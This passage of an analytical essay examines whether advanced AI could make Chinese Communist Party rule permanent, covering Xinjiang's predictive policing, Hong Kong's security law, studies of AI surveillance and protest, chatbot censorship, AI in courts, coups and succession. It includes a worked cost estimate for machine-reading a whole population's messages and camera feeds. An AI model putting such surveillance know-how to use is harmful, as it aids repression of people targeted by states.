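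Beijing firmly opposed the release of the assessment in a diplomatic note, reproduced in The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment* (2022), and called it a "farce" promoted by Western powers. OHCHR published the government's reply alongside its own findings. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational centres for people who had committed minor offences, and that they reduced both extremism and poverty. At the end of 2019, officials announced that all the trainees had graduated.

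That account is partly true. Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, and any government would have responded. But most of the behaviour that the platform flagged has no clear connection to violence. Beijing claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the five years to 2019, but four prefectures put more people than that into the camps in a single week.

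The party could have built the camps without AI. Under Mao it sent millions of people to labour camps using paper files and informers, and it kept most of the population close to home through household registration. But a modern economy needs workers who can move about, so the old controls had become too expensive. Human Rights Watch notes that the platform let the authorities bring back Mao-era control over movement at different levels for different people, confining some to a cell and others to a district while the rest travelled to work. The most important thing about Xinjiang for the forecast of entrenchment may be that technology lowered the economic cost of a kind of repression that the party had given up elsewhere.

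### Hong Kong needed police and judges

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in 1984. China promised that after it took over in 1997 the territory would have a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence, with its own legislature and independent courts. Residents would keep their freedoms of speech, press, assembly and association, and none of this would change for 50 years. The two governments registered the declaration at the UN as a treaty, but it has no means of enforcement. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document with no practical significance.

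In 2019 a bill to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of protest in Hong Kong, some of it violent, and police made more than 10,000 arrests. Beijing responded with the National Security Law, which the national legislature's standing committee imposed on 30 June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong. The law created four offences (secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces) with sentences of up to life. Hong Kong's chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, defendants have no presumption of bail, and Beijing can move some trials to the mainland. The law also covers what non-residents do outside Hong Kong, so in principle an American who lobbies Congress for sanctions on China is breaking it.

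By mid-2025 the Hong Kong police had arrested roughly 330 people for national security offences, and the courts had convicted about half of them. The largest trial concerned an unofficial primary that opposition parties held to choose candidates for the legislature. In November 2024 judges sentenced 45 participants to between four and ten years in prison. The newspaper *Apple Daily* closed in 2021 after the authorities froze its assets, and in February 2026 its founder, Jimmy Lai, received a 20-year sentence. In 2021 Beijing rewrote the election rules to cut the directly elected seats from half the legislature to 20 out of 90 and to screen every candidate for loyalty.

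None of this required AI. The defendants in the primary case had campaigned in public, and Lai published his newspaper under his own name. The party dismantled an organised opposition in a city of more than seven million people using a statute, police who enforced it and judges who applied it.

In 2024 the Hong Kong police began SmartView, a camera programme that had installed around 4,000 cameras by the following year and is due to reach 60,000 by 2028. The city's security secretary said in 2025 that the police would add facial recognition, possibly before the end of that year. The government says the cameras are for fighting ordinary crime, and they have helped to solve such crimes. They would make the most difference against an anonymous crowd like that of 2019, when many protesters wore masks and some pulled down "smart" lampposts that they suspected were used for surveillance.

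Hong Kong is therefore strong evidence that the party will break a promise when it thinks its authority is at stake, but it provides little evidence about what AI does for the party.

### Does surveillance technology reduce protest?

Anecdotes from Xinjiang can't show whether AI reduces unrest in Chinese cities, because a government that buys surveillance equipment usually tightens other controls too. The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues made the best attempt to separate the effect of AI from that of other controls in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news coverage. They matched these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies awarded to facial-recognition AI companies.

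Unrest led local police to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), the police there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. In the following year they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits were in desk jobs.

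Finding out whether the equipment works is harder, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused unrest. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which police can't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and visibility help to predict whether it also breaks out in a given place. The economists compared how prefectures with more and less police AI responded to similar conditions. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and the combination of AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

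This is careful work, but the headline figure covers only unrest that depends on the weather, which is presumably the less determined kind. It does not mean that AI prevents a quarter of all Chinese protests. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version it just misses the usual threshold of statistical significance, though it passes once the economists allow for differences in population. Since the unrest data come from news reports, a police force that kept protests out of the news could look as though it had prevented them. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event, which counts against that explanation. They also say they don't believe that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

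They also found that within two years of winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including software for commercial customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. This finding has had less attention than their other one but may matter more in the long run. Economists usually expect autocracy to hold back innovation, but here spending on repression was helping to pay for it, so the party had less reason to choose between control and growth.

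In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that digital surveillance lets dictators spend less on pleasing the public. People hide their opinions, so a ruler without surveillance can't tell opponents from supporters and has to keep everyone reasonably content, for instance with schools, clinics and welfare. With surveillance, he can find and arrest the few who might organise a revolt.

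Xu tested this on Chinese counties, which acquired digital police systems at different times. He compared changes in counties that had just received the systems with changes in those still waiting, which removed national trends and fixed differences between places. Counties with the new systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The technology was mainly databases and networks from before the AI boom, so the study doesn't directly test the effects of facial recognition or language models. The mechanism should still apply to any technology that helps a government identify its enemies. It also means that surveillance can hurt people who never protest, by reducing the public goods they receive.

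The protests of November 2022 are a useful check on both studies. Crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper against the government's Covid lockdowns, despite what was probably the densest surveillance network in the world. The network did help the police find protesters afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that officers visited the homes of people who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police. Within weeks the government dropped most of the lockdown policy. The economy and the spread of the virus were already pushing it to do so, but the episode fits Xu's argument that arresting a few people works only while most of the others aren't angry about the same thing.

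### Language models in censorship

All of that research predates the spread of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The most detailed source on what has changed since is the ASPI study by Ryan and colleagues. It relies largely on purchasing notices, company marketing, job advertisements and police announcements, with some direct testing of Chinese models. Such documents are good evidence of what officials want and buy, but not of how well the technology works, because vendors and police both have reasons to boast. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the study.

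AI has taken over most of the labour of censorship. Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built automated systems to check their own services and now sell them to smaller companies. The software scans text, images, audio and video, deletes obvious violations within seconds and passes doubtful cases to a person. Tencent's product can also check group chats and announcements on workplace platforms. Ranking algorithms do much of the work without deleting anything, by pushing sensitive posts down until hardly anyone sees them. A regulation in force since 2022 also requires platforms to use these algorithms to promote "positive energy", which in practice often means praise for party policies.

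Censors still need human reviewers because software fails to catch satire, puns and coded references, and because the party keeps changing what it allows. Ryan and colleagues examined a sample of 100 advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen" and offered most recruits between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low pay for a graduate. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, and the researchers expect that censors will need fewer reviewers as a result.

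Chatbots in China have to pass a political test. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and must test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Ryan and colleagues also tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems. Censorship by a chatbot is harder to notice, because a false or partial answer doesn't leave the visible gap that a deleted post can. Ryan calls this "informational gaslighting" in IPS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

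Minority languages are a partial exception. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because serving a few million speakers isn't worth the expense. The state has responded with funding, including for a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of the laboratory's stated purposes is to monitor public opinion in those languages. Companies still advertise for human censors who can read them.

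### Policing and courts

Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China vary widely. A magazine of the *People's Daily* gave 20 million in 2017, a later report attributed 600 million to a single police programme, and there is no official total. The number matters less than whether anyone can use the pictures, so many cities have built a "city brain", a control centre that pools data from cameras, sensors and emergency calls. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It deals with rubbish collection and illegal parking, and one town's part of the system must also raise an alarm when a crowd gathers.

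In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek's models to such systems. A bureau in Gansu province said its version could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that these uses are at a fairly early stage, and some of the announcements probably reflect the fashion for DeepSeek that spring. Older methods already worked for simple tasks. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

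AI companies see some of the demand for surveillance directly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI saw someone drafting a proposal, not a working system, but the idea is plainly the same as that of the Xinjiang platform eight years earlier, with a better tool now available.

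In the courts, prosecutors have gone furthest in using AI. The voice-recognition company iFlyTek developed Shanghai's 206 System, which combines police, prosecution and court files and advises on whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers learn the recommendation but not how the system reached it. Shanghai prosecutors have since trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain why in writing and get a superior's approval. In both examples that Ryan and colleagues quote, the official who chooses leniency has to justify the decision.

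Chinese courts convicted 99.7 percent of defendants in 2024 and acquitted only 418, so AI can hardly make them convict more people. It can make them faster, and officials in Anhui province say their system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by at least half. AI also gives superiors a record of every official who departs from the recommended outcome, much as the Xinjiang app scores the police who use it. Courts in other countries use AI too, including more than 140 programs in Brazil and software that recommends sentences in Malaysia. A Chinese defendant is worse off mainly because the party controls the police, the prosecutors and the judges, so a lawyer has nobody independent to complain to about the software. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI has increased the existing dangers in Chinese justice more than it has created new ones.

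### The score that doesn't exist

China has no national social credit score that AI raises or lowers according to each citizen's behaviour, though many people outside the country believe it does. The belief seems to combine several separate things. The central government published a plan for a "social credit system" in 2014, and most of what followed concerns whether companies pay their taxes, meet safety rules and honour contracts. Some towns experimented with points for residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started everyone at 1,000 and took points away for offences such as traffic violations, but these schemes were local and usually had mild consequences. Sesame Credit, which does give individuals a score, is a commercial product of Jack Ma's company Ant.

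The most forceful part of China's social credit system is a blacklist of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, and in 2018 the authorities blocked more than 17 million attempts to buy plane tickets. The list has also caught critics. The journalist Liu Hu, who had accused officials of corruption, found in 2017 that he couldn't book a flight because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case. Enforcing the blacklist requires a court order, an identity number and a ticket office that checks the list, but no AI.

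## Would an overwhelming advantage tighten or loosen control at home?

The Xinjiang platform could send a name to an officer's phone, but an officer still had to knock on the door. Every dictatorship depends on people like that officer, who can refuse an order, carry it out badly, lie about the result or join a plot. Without free elections or independent courts, their unreliability is one of the few checks on a ruler. The argument that AI could make the Party's rule permanent is that it could do these people's work and so remove that check.

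Amodei describes the check as a limit on cruelty, because most people will only go so far in hurting others on command. Anthropic makes the same argument in *2028*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces them, describes the check as bargaining power. It argues that a government can't do too much harm to the families of its soldiers and police, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. The paper adds that the public has always had revolt as a last resort, but a state able to predict unrest could stop it before it put any pressure on the government.

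### Soldiers who refuse

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His army entered the city under other officers, and the PLA killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. That October in Leipzig, East Germany, about 70,000 people marched past armed police and soldiers who did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

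One general's refusal to act against the protesters in Beijing did not save them, because the party could quickly replace him. Refusals endanger a government when they spread, so AI could reduce that danger without replacing every enforcer. If machines did nine-tenths of the work, the ruler could fill the remaining posts with the most loyal tenth of the police and pay them very well. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, which may be an early, mild example of machines replacing enforcers.

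But the work AI has taken over so far is mostly desk work, such as watching screens and sorting files. Clearing protesters from a square or guarding a prison still takes people, and no country has robots that could do these jobs on a national scale. A superintelligence using China's factories might build them. Until then, the party can use AI to help find its opponents but will still need people willing to arrest them.

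*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the opposite prediction, that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure. An AI system has no career to lose and no fear of prison, so the usual ways of disciplining officials don't work on it. The paper concludes that "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all, but a ruler doesn't need loyalty from a machine that reliably does what he tells it. The prediction therefore depends on whether AI stays controllable, which the party also worries about.

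### What rulers don't hear

Frightened people tell a dictator what he wants to hear. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, Mao's campaign to industrialise the countryside, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The same fear hides opposition, since citizens who hate the government have good reason to pretend they support it.

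AI could let the leadership bypass its own officials and read what people write to one another. It would also be cheaper than informers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers for a population of 16 million, but still failed to save the state. Amodei suggests that a powerful AI might even list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

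Nobody knows whether such a system could be built. People who know that a machine is reading their messages will write what they think is safe, so better surveillance collects less honest material. AI would have to infer opinions from behaviour that people can't easily fake. The Xinjiang platform, which flagged people for their electricity use and for using the back door, shows how unreliable such inferences can be.

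### The price of reading everything

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI did not create authoritarian practices but has dramatically cut the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. A rough calculation illustrates the cost of using AI to read a whole population's words. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people produces 10,000 tokens a day (the words or pieces of words that language models process), or about 7,500 English words. That is more than most people write, so it leaves room for some recorded speech. If a model reads a million tokens for $0.10, reading all 14 trillion tokens would cost $1.4 million a day, or $511 million a year.

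Actual prices are both above and below that assumption. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed its cheaper model, V4 Flash, at $0.22 per million tokens of new input off-peak and $0.44 at peak times. V4 Flash is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, and Doubleword, which processes large jobs overnight, charges $0.05 for the same amount.

For comparison, China officially spent 1.44 trillion yuan (about $214 billion) on internal security in 2022, or 5.5 percent of all government spending. This covered police, courts, prosecutors and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. No comparable recent total is available because localities pay for most policing and the annual budget report breaks down only central spending, as ChinaPower's *Making Sense of China’s Government Budget* explains. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 12/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute,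 puts total budget spending in 2025 at 28.7 trillion yuan. If the security share stayed at 5.5 percent, China spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan, or roughly $220 billion, on internal security that year.

| Price per million tokens | Source of price | Cost per year | Share of security spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Doubleword, overnight | $256 million | 0.1% |
| $0.10 | Assumption | $511 million | 0.2% |
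| $0.22 | DeepSeek, off-peak | $1.1 billion | 0.5% |
| $0.44 | DeepSeek, peak | $2.2 billion | 1.0% |

Having the model write a 100-token note on every person every day would add only about $34 million a year at DeepSeek's off-peak price. Computing capacity is not an obvious obstacle either, since China's National Data Administration said the country's AI services were already handling more than 30 trillion tokens a day by mid-2025.

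Video costs far more. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that having AI look at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming 1,000 tokens per frame and the same $0.10 price. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, this would cost $69 billion, and for 300 million cameras, which is within the range of estimates for China, it would cost $208 billion, nearly the whole security budget. Patel expects the cost of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would bring the cost for 300 million cameras down to about $2 billion a year within two years. Ordinary facial recognition is already much cheaper, but it can't describe what people are doing.

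Cost therefore doesn't prevent the Chinese state from having a machine read all its citizens' messages. Access to data is one of the harder problems that the calculation leaves out. The state can demand messages from WeChat, the country's main messaging app, but a model can analyze a conversation in a kitchen only if something records it. Data is also spread across thousands of incompatible company and local government systems.

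Errors are a bigger problem. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is seriously trying to organise opposition, which would be 140,000 people. A model that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 14 million innocent people, or 100 for each real organiser. China has about two million police officers, so each would have seven innocent people to investigate. A better model could shorten the list a great deal by rereading the doubtful cases, but someone would still have to act on those that remained.

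In southern Xinjiang, the party accepted errors like these and detained people anyway. Doing the same across China would mean detaining engineers, taxpayers and the children of officials. That has been a strong reason for restraint, but that reason would weaken if AI also did the engineers' work.

### Coups and succession

Dictators have more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed more than two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

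China had its own palace coup in October 1976, four weeks after Mao died. His designated successor, Hua Guofeng, joined senior military figures to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies, together known as the "Gang of Four". The plotters needed the help of the commander of the leadership's guard unit, and he agreed. If the guards had been machines that obeyed only one person, the plotters would have needed that person's help instead.

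AI might therefore change who could stage a coup without ending the danger. Somebody has to install the system, update it and decide whose orders it accepts, so a few engineers could become as dangerous to the ruler as the guard commander once was. Amodei fears having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, since a handful of people could then use it without anyone else's cooperation. He is writing about democracies, but the same concentration of control would tempt a Chinese general. The ruler could watch the engineers with AI and split access among rivals. His safety would depend on details of computer security that no forecast specifies.

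Succession is harder to automate. A dictator creates a rival if he names an heir and invites a power struggle after his death if he doesn't. Liu Shaoqi, Mao's first chosen successor, died in custody, and Lin Biao, the second, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Hua Guofeng, the third, lost control to Deng Xiaoping within about two years of Mao's death. An AI system that obeyed the heir only after the ruler's death would solve much of this problem, because being named would give the heir no power while the ruler was alive. Medicine might also postpone the problem by extending the ruler's life. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that, by some predictions, people might live to 150 this century.

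Securing the succession with a system that carried out a dead ruler's wishes would prevent the kind of relaxation that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao, the two greatest in the history of communist rule. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners from the labour camps. Mao's death led to Deng's reforms, which gave Chinese people far more freedom over where they worked and how they lived.

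### Would a ruler who can't fall relax?

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) makes the best-known case that entrenchment could loosen control. Its author, who works on international AI governance, reasons that a government rules harshly because it fears losing power. If superintelligence made overthrow impossible and everybody knew it, protests and dissident speech would matter much less. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, so the state would have less reason to police opinions in advance. Citizens would still be unfree, but the state might forbid only violent rebellion.

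Some evidence from China supports this. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied deleted posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese websites for a 2013 article. They found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together in the street, even if the posts supported the government. A party that feared organisation more than criticism would behave this way, and it might tolerate more speech once organising became hopeless. Research on many countries also finds that governments repress more when people challenge them, which the political scientist Christian Davenport calls the "law of coercive responsiveness".

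OscarD also raises the main objection, that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. OscarD adds that free speech may not be worth much if it can't change anything, and only tentatively expects people in China to have somewhat more personal freedom than they do today.

History mostly supports the objection. By 1934 Stalin had defeated every rival, and his party held what it called the Congress of Victors. Within five years the police had arrested more than half of the delegates, and in 1937 and 1938 the state executed about 680,000 people. North Korea's Kim family has faced no serious revolt for decades, yet in 2020 the country introduced the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and music on a large scale. In China, the party was far more secure in 2022 than just after 1989, but its censorship was stricter than in the years King and his colleagues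 studied. Internal security spending doubled between 2012 and 2022, although its share of the budget hardly changed.

Taiwan is the most important counterexample. The Kuomintang, the party that lost the Chinese civil war, ruled the island under martial law for 38 years before lifting it in 1987. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *From Development to Democracy* (2022) that ruling parties in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia allowed democracy because they were strong enough to expect to win elections. The Kuomintang won the first direct presidential election, in 1996, and lost the next one. But it also faced pressure from its own citizens and from Washington, which it relied on for arms. A party with a decisive AI advantage would have the same confidence but would not face pressure from its citizens or from Washington.

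None of these rulers was as safe as OscarD imagines. Stalin constantly suspected plots, and the Kims live next to a richer Korea whose existence discredits them. Readers of Amodei's essay disagreed about whether this matters. One suggested that an unremovable ruler might become indifferent to dissent. Another replied that the party had seemed unremovable even before it installed the cameras. A third thought that perfectly safe dictators behave very differently from almost perfectly safe ones, so the past might be a poor guide.

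The third reader's logic is right, but AI also makes repression cheaper, which works in the other direction. A ruler who cares only about staying in power will police speech if it costs less than the reduction in his risk of overthrow multiplied by the value he puts on ruling. Suppose he values staying in power at $20 trillion, about one year of China's economic output. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, reading everyone's messages would be worth the money if it reduced the chance of his overthrow by one in 18,000. He would save money by stopping only if his fear of overthrow fell almost to zero. Repression also stifles ideas and makes workers sullen, but these harms shrink too if AI does the inventing and the work.

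Repression also has causes other than fear of overthrow. The party wants Uyghurs and Tibetans to become more like the Han majority, and local officials silence people who expose their corruption. Another reader of Amodei's essay thought the ability to crush one's enemies is part of what attracts people to absolute power. OscarD's argument has some force for political speech that the party censors purely out of fear, but much less for the repression of Uyghurs who want to raise their children as Muslims.

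### Life under permanent party rule

OscarD predicts that society would be comfortable but stagnant. Average welfare would be fairly high, partly because an economy planned by superintelligence would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But one or a few leaders would hold all the power, and society would make little moral or political progress. OscarD believes that most expansions of moral concern in recent centuries, such as those to women, minorities and animals, began in the West, and that an open society is more likely to discover what today's ideologies get wrong. Taiwan's example suggests that the party, rather than Chinese culture, is the obstacle to such progress. If humanity spreads through space, the gap between a "pretty good" future and an excellent one could be astronomical, so OscarD concludes that an American lead is better.

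OscarD takes a roughly utilitarian view, judging outcomes by total welfare, and acknowledges that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will find the picture considerably worse. The persecution of minorities carries little weight on the utilitarian view, because trillions of future people would outnumber today's victims and the minorities might by then have assimilated, "if brutally". It would matter more to someone who thinks a government's treatment of minorities shows how it will treat anyone inconvenient.

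Present-day happiness is weak evidence for the prediction about welfare. One reader noted that China ranks 68th of 147 countries in the *World Happiness Report*, scoring 5.9 out of 10 against Taiwan's 6.7. Another, Joseph_Chu, cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China first, but withdrew the point after learning that Ipsos had polled only online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population. China's middling rank suggests that people can live tolerably under the party, but the party still needs their labour and taxes.

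The optimistic forecast is weakest on how the party would treat citizens it no longer needs. Joseph_Chu argued that a nominally communist party might distribute AI's wealth more equally than American company owners would. OscarD thought the party would probably still provide for its people, but worried that a state might neglect citizens who are neither economically useful nor politically powerful. Xu Xu's finding that Chinese counties provided fewer public goods after acquiring digital surveillance lends that worry some support. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that unemployed and disaffected citizens will threaten authoritarian states. They might in the early years, but people without jobs can't strike, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from their anger.

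Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, was the most prominent reader to question the preference for America. He considered a future dominated by either America or the party incredibly risky. He wrote that he was "pretty torn" and might slightly prefer the party, despite his family's history with it. He pointed out that the West also has ideas OscarD would find repugnant, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. He also doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI, and feared that groups with vast computing power would break away and live by their own rules.

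David Althaus challenged the point about punishment with a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Between 16 and 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme and eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Wei Dai replied that the Chinese participants seemed to have answered less carefully, and a co-author defended the survey's checks. The difference is small, and ordinary people's views would matter little if one or a few leaders decide. Wei Dai's doubts about Western government are more serious, because they mean the alternative to party rule may not be liberal democracy as it exists today.

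Another reader, titotal, thought the forecast was too static, since the beliefs of China's leaders have changed radically several times in a century. OscarD answered that superintelligence could be used to lock in a leader's values. Both could be right. China's biggest changes of direction came when one group of leaders replaced another, so the forecast of stagnation depends on the assumption that AI would prevent such replacements.

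### One man or the whole party

OscarD pays little attention to who would hold power, on the grounds that it is already highly concentrated in China. But party rule and one-man rule would develop differently. If AI protected the party as an institution, it would defeat uprisings, but leaders could still remove one another. Factions would still compete, a failed policy could still end a career, and a new generation might hold different views. If AI protected only Xi or a successor, the Politburo would have no more power over him than the public had.

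A ruler like that might not need the party much either. Its members run the ministries, inform on their neighbours and pass orders down to villages, and AI could do much of this. When Mao turned on the party during the Cultural Revolution, he encouraged students to attack its officials and eventually had to call in the army to restore order. A ruler with automated police could purge the party without risking similar chaos.

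One-man rule would probably also be harsher. In a 2020 study of dictatorships, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu found that repression increases as a leader concentrates power in his own hands. One reader of Amodei's essay distinguished a ruler's personal security from his regime's. The two can conflict, since jailing a competent general weakens the regime but may make the ruler safer.

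China's security forces are less centralized than its political system. Provincial and local governments paid for 86 percent of internal security spending in 2022, up from 83 percent in 2012, and local police chiefs have considerable discretion. A national AI system could let Beijing monitor every county directly and overrule those chiefs. The armed forces already answer to Xi, so he would probably gain control of military AI first.

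Other senior leaders have an obvious interest in preventing Xi from controlling the system alone. They could insist that several people authorise any use of it, much as some countries require two officers to launch a nuclear missile. They would have to insist on this while Xi still needed generals and engineers to build the system, because afterwards they would have nothing to bargain with. But they let him abolish the presidential term limit in 2018 and haven't stopped him from purging the high command since. If the Party gains a decisive AI advantage while Xi is in charge, one-man control seems more likely than collective control.

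## Does the party seek regime security or world leadership?

Scholars were arguing about China's aims abroad long before anyone connected them with AI. They usually ask whether China is a status quo power, broadly content with the existing distribution of territory and influence, or a revisionist power, which wants to change it. *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, a 2003 paper by the Harvard political scientist Iain Johnston, compared China's conduct with a set of indicators and found it more status quo in some respects than a growing number of sceptics believed. China's economy was then about a seventh the size of the American economy and is now roughly two-thirds its size.

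Rush Doshi, who later helped run China policy in Joe Biden's White House, argues in *The long game* (2021) that Beijing has been working since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and now worldwide. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reply that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry mostly about stability at home. AI forecasters have taken up this disagreement, though neither work is about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner assumes that the party wants a world order centred on China, while Panickssery assumes that it doesn't.

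### What the party says it must protect

Beijing uses the term "core interests" for matters on which it says it will not compromise. A September 2011 white paper officially defined them for the first time. According to *What China Doesn't Want*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Kang, Wong and Chan, they included the party's primacy, political stability, sovereignty, territorial integrity, and economic and social development. The list has not changed under Xi.

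In May 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper on national security. Scobell and He (2026) point out in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* that the white paper calls "political security" (the authority and rule of the party) the core of national security. It ranks keeping the party in power and preserving the socialist system above every other aim. The party thus treats the country's safety and its own survival in power as the same thing, while most governments would distinguish the two.

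The Chinese government at first published the full text of its national security white paper only in Chinese, with a short, milder abstract in English. International Campaign for Tibet's *CCP regime dominance at the core of China’s national security* notes that the abstract omitted the claim that party rule is the bedrock of security and named "the people's security" as the ultimate goal. In the bilingual edition that followed, the Chinese government (2025) says it wants to share its experience with other countries and rejects coercion in the name of security. The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* reads the white paper as a bid for global leadership.

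The difference between the versions supports the view that the party cares most about regime security, the survival of its own rule. The sentence that officials kept from foreign readers was about staying in power, not about leading the world. A secret 2013 directive, known as Document No. 9, also supports this view. It warned officials that seven ideas, including constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press, threatened the party's control of China.

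Scobell and He think party leaders feel fairly safe in the short term but fear for their rule in the longer term, because they believe Washington wants to end party rule and break up China. Much of the Chinese public shares some of this fear. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University in Beijing, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said the United States aims to contain China's development.

### Counting the party's words

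Kang, Wong and Chan tried to determine China's aims systematically. They used computer-assisted text analysis on more than 12,000 articles from the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They also drew on *Qiushi*, the magazine in which the party explains its latest policies to its members. They tracked three expressions that American analysts often cite or, in the authors' view, ignore.

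According to research summarised in a review published by Sinica, "struggle" (*douzheng*) overwhelmingly refers to problems at home, such as corruption, poverty and poor administration. The word has been part of everyday party language since Mao, and its English translation makes it sound more warlike than it is, as if the party were preparing to fight foreigners.

"The East is rising and the West is declining" has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Kang and colleagues say that the phrase describes a trend without stating a goal, and that Xi often follows it with the third expression, that China has no intention of changing or replacing the United States. But their own example of Xi using the phrase comes from an internal speech in 2023. If leaders use the phrase among themselves and editors seldom print it, the article count is a poor measure of how much it matters to them.

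The authors also analysed the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that the main theme was cooperation. They then closely read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English, and found no statement that China wanted to be a hegemon that set the world's rules alone.

"What Does China Want?" concludes that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". It calls them unambiguous because Chinese leaders keep repeating that they care about borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. It calls them enduring because almost every major claim goes back at least to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, so neither Xi nor the party invented them. It calls them limited because they haven't grown with China's power. The paper says that China bullies its neighbours but doesn't want to conquer them, and that its main concerns are Hong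 Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, which other countries have agreed are Chinese.

Anyone who counts Taiwan as already Chinese can call the party content with the status quo even if it plans to take the island. But taking it would put 23 million people under the rule of a party that has never governed the island. Washington "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but has never endorsed it.

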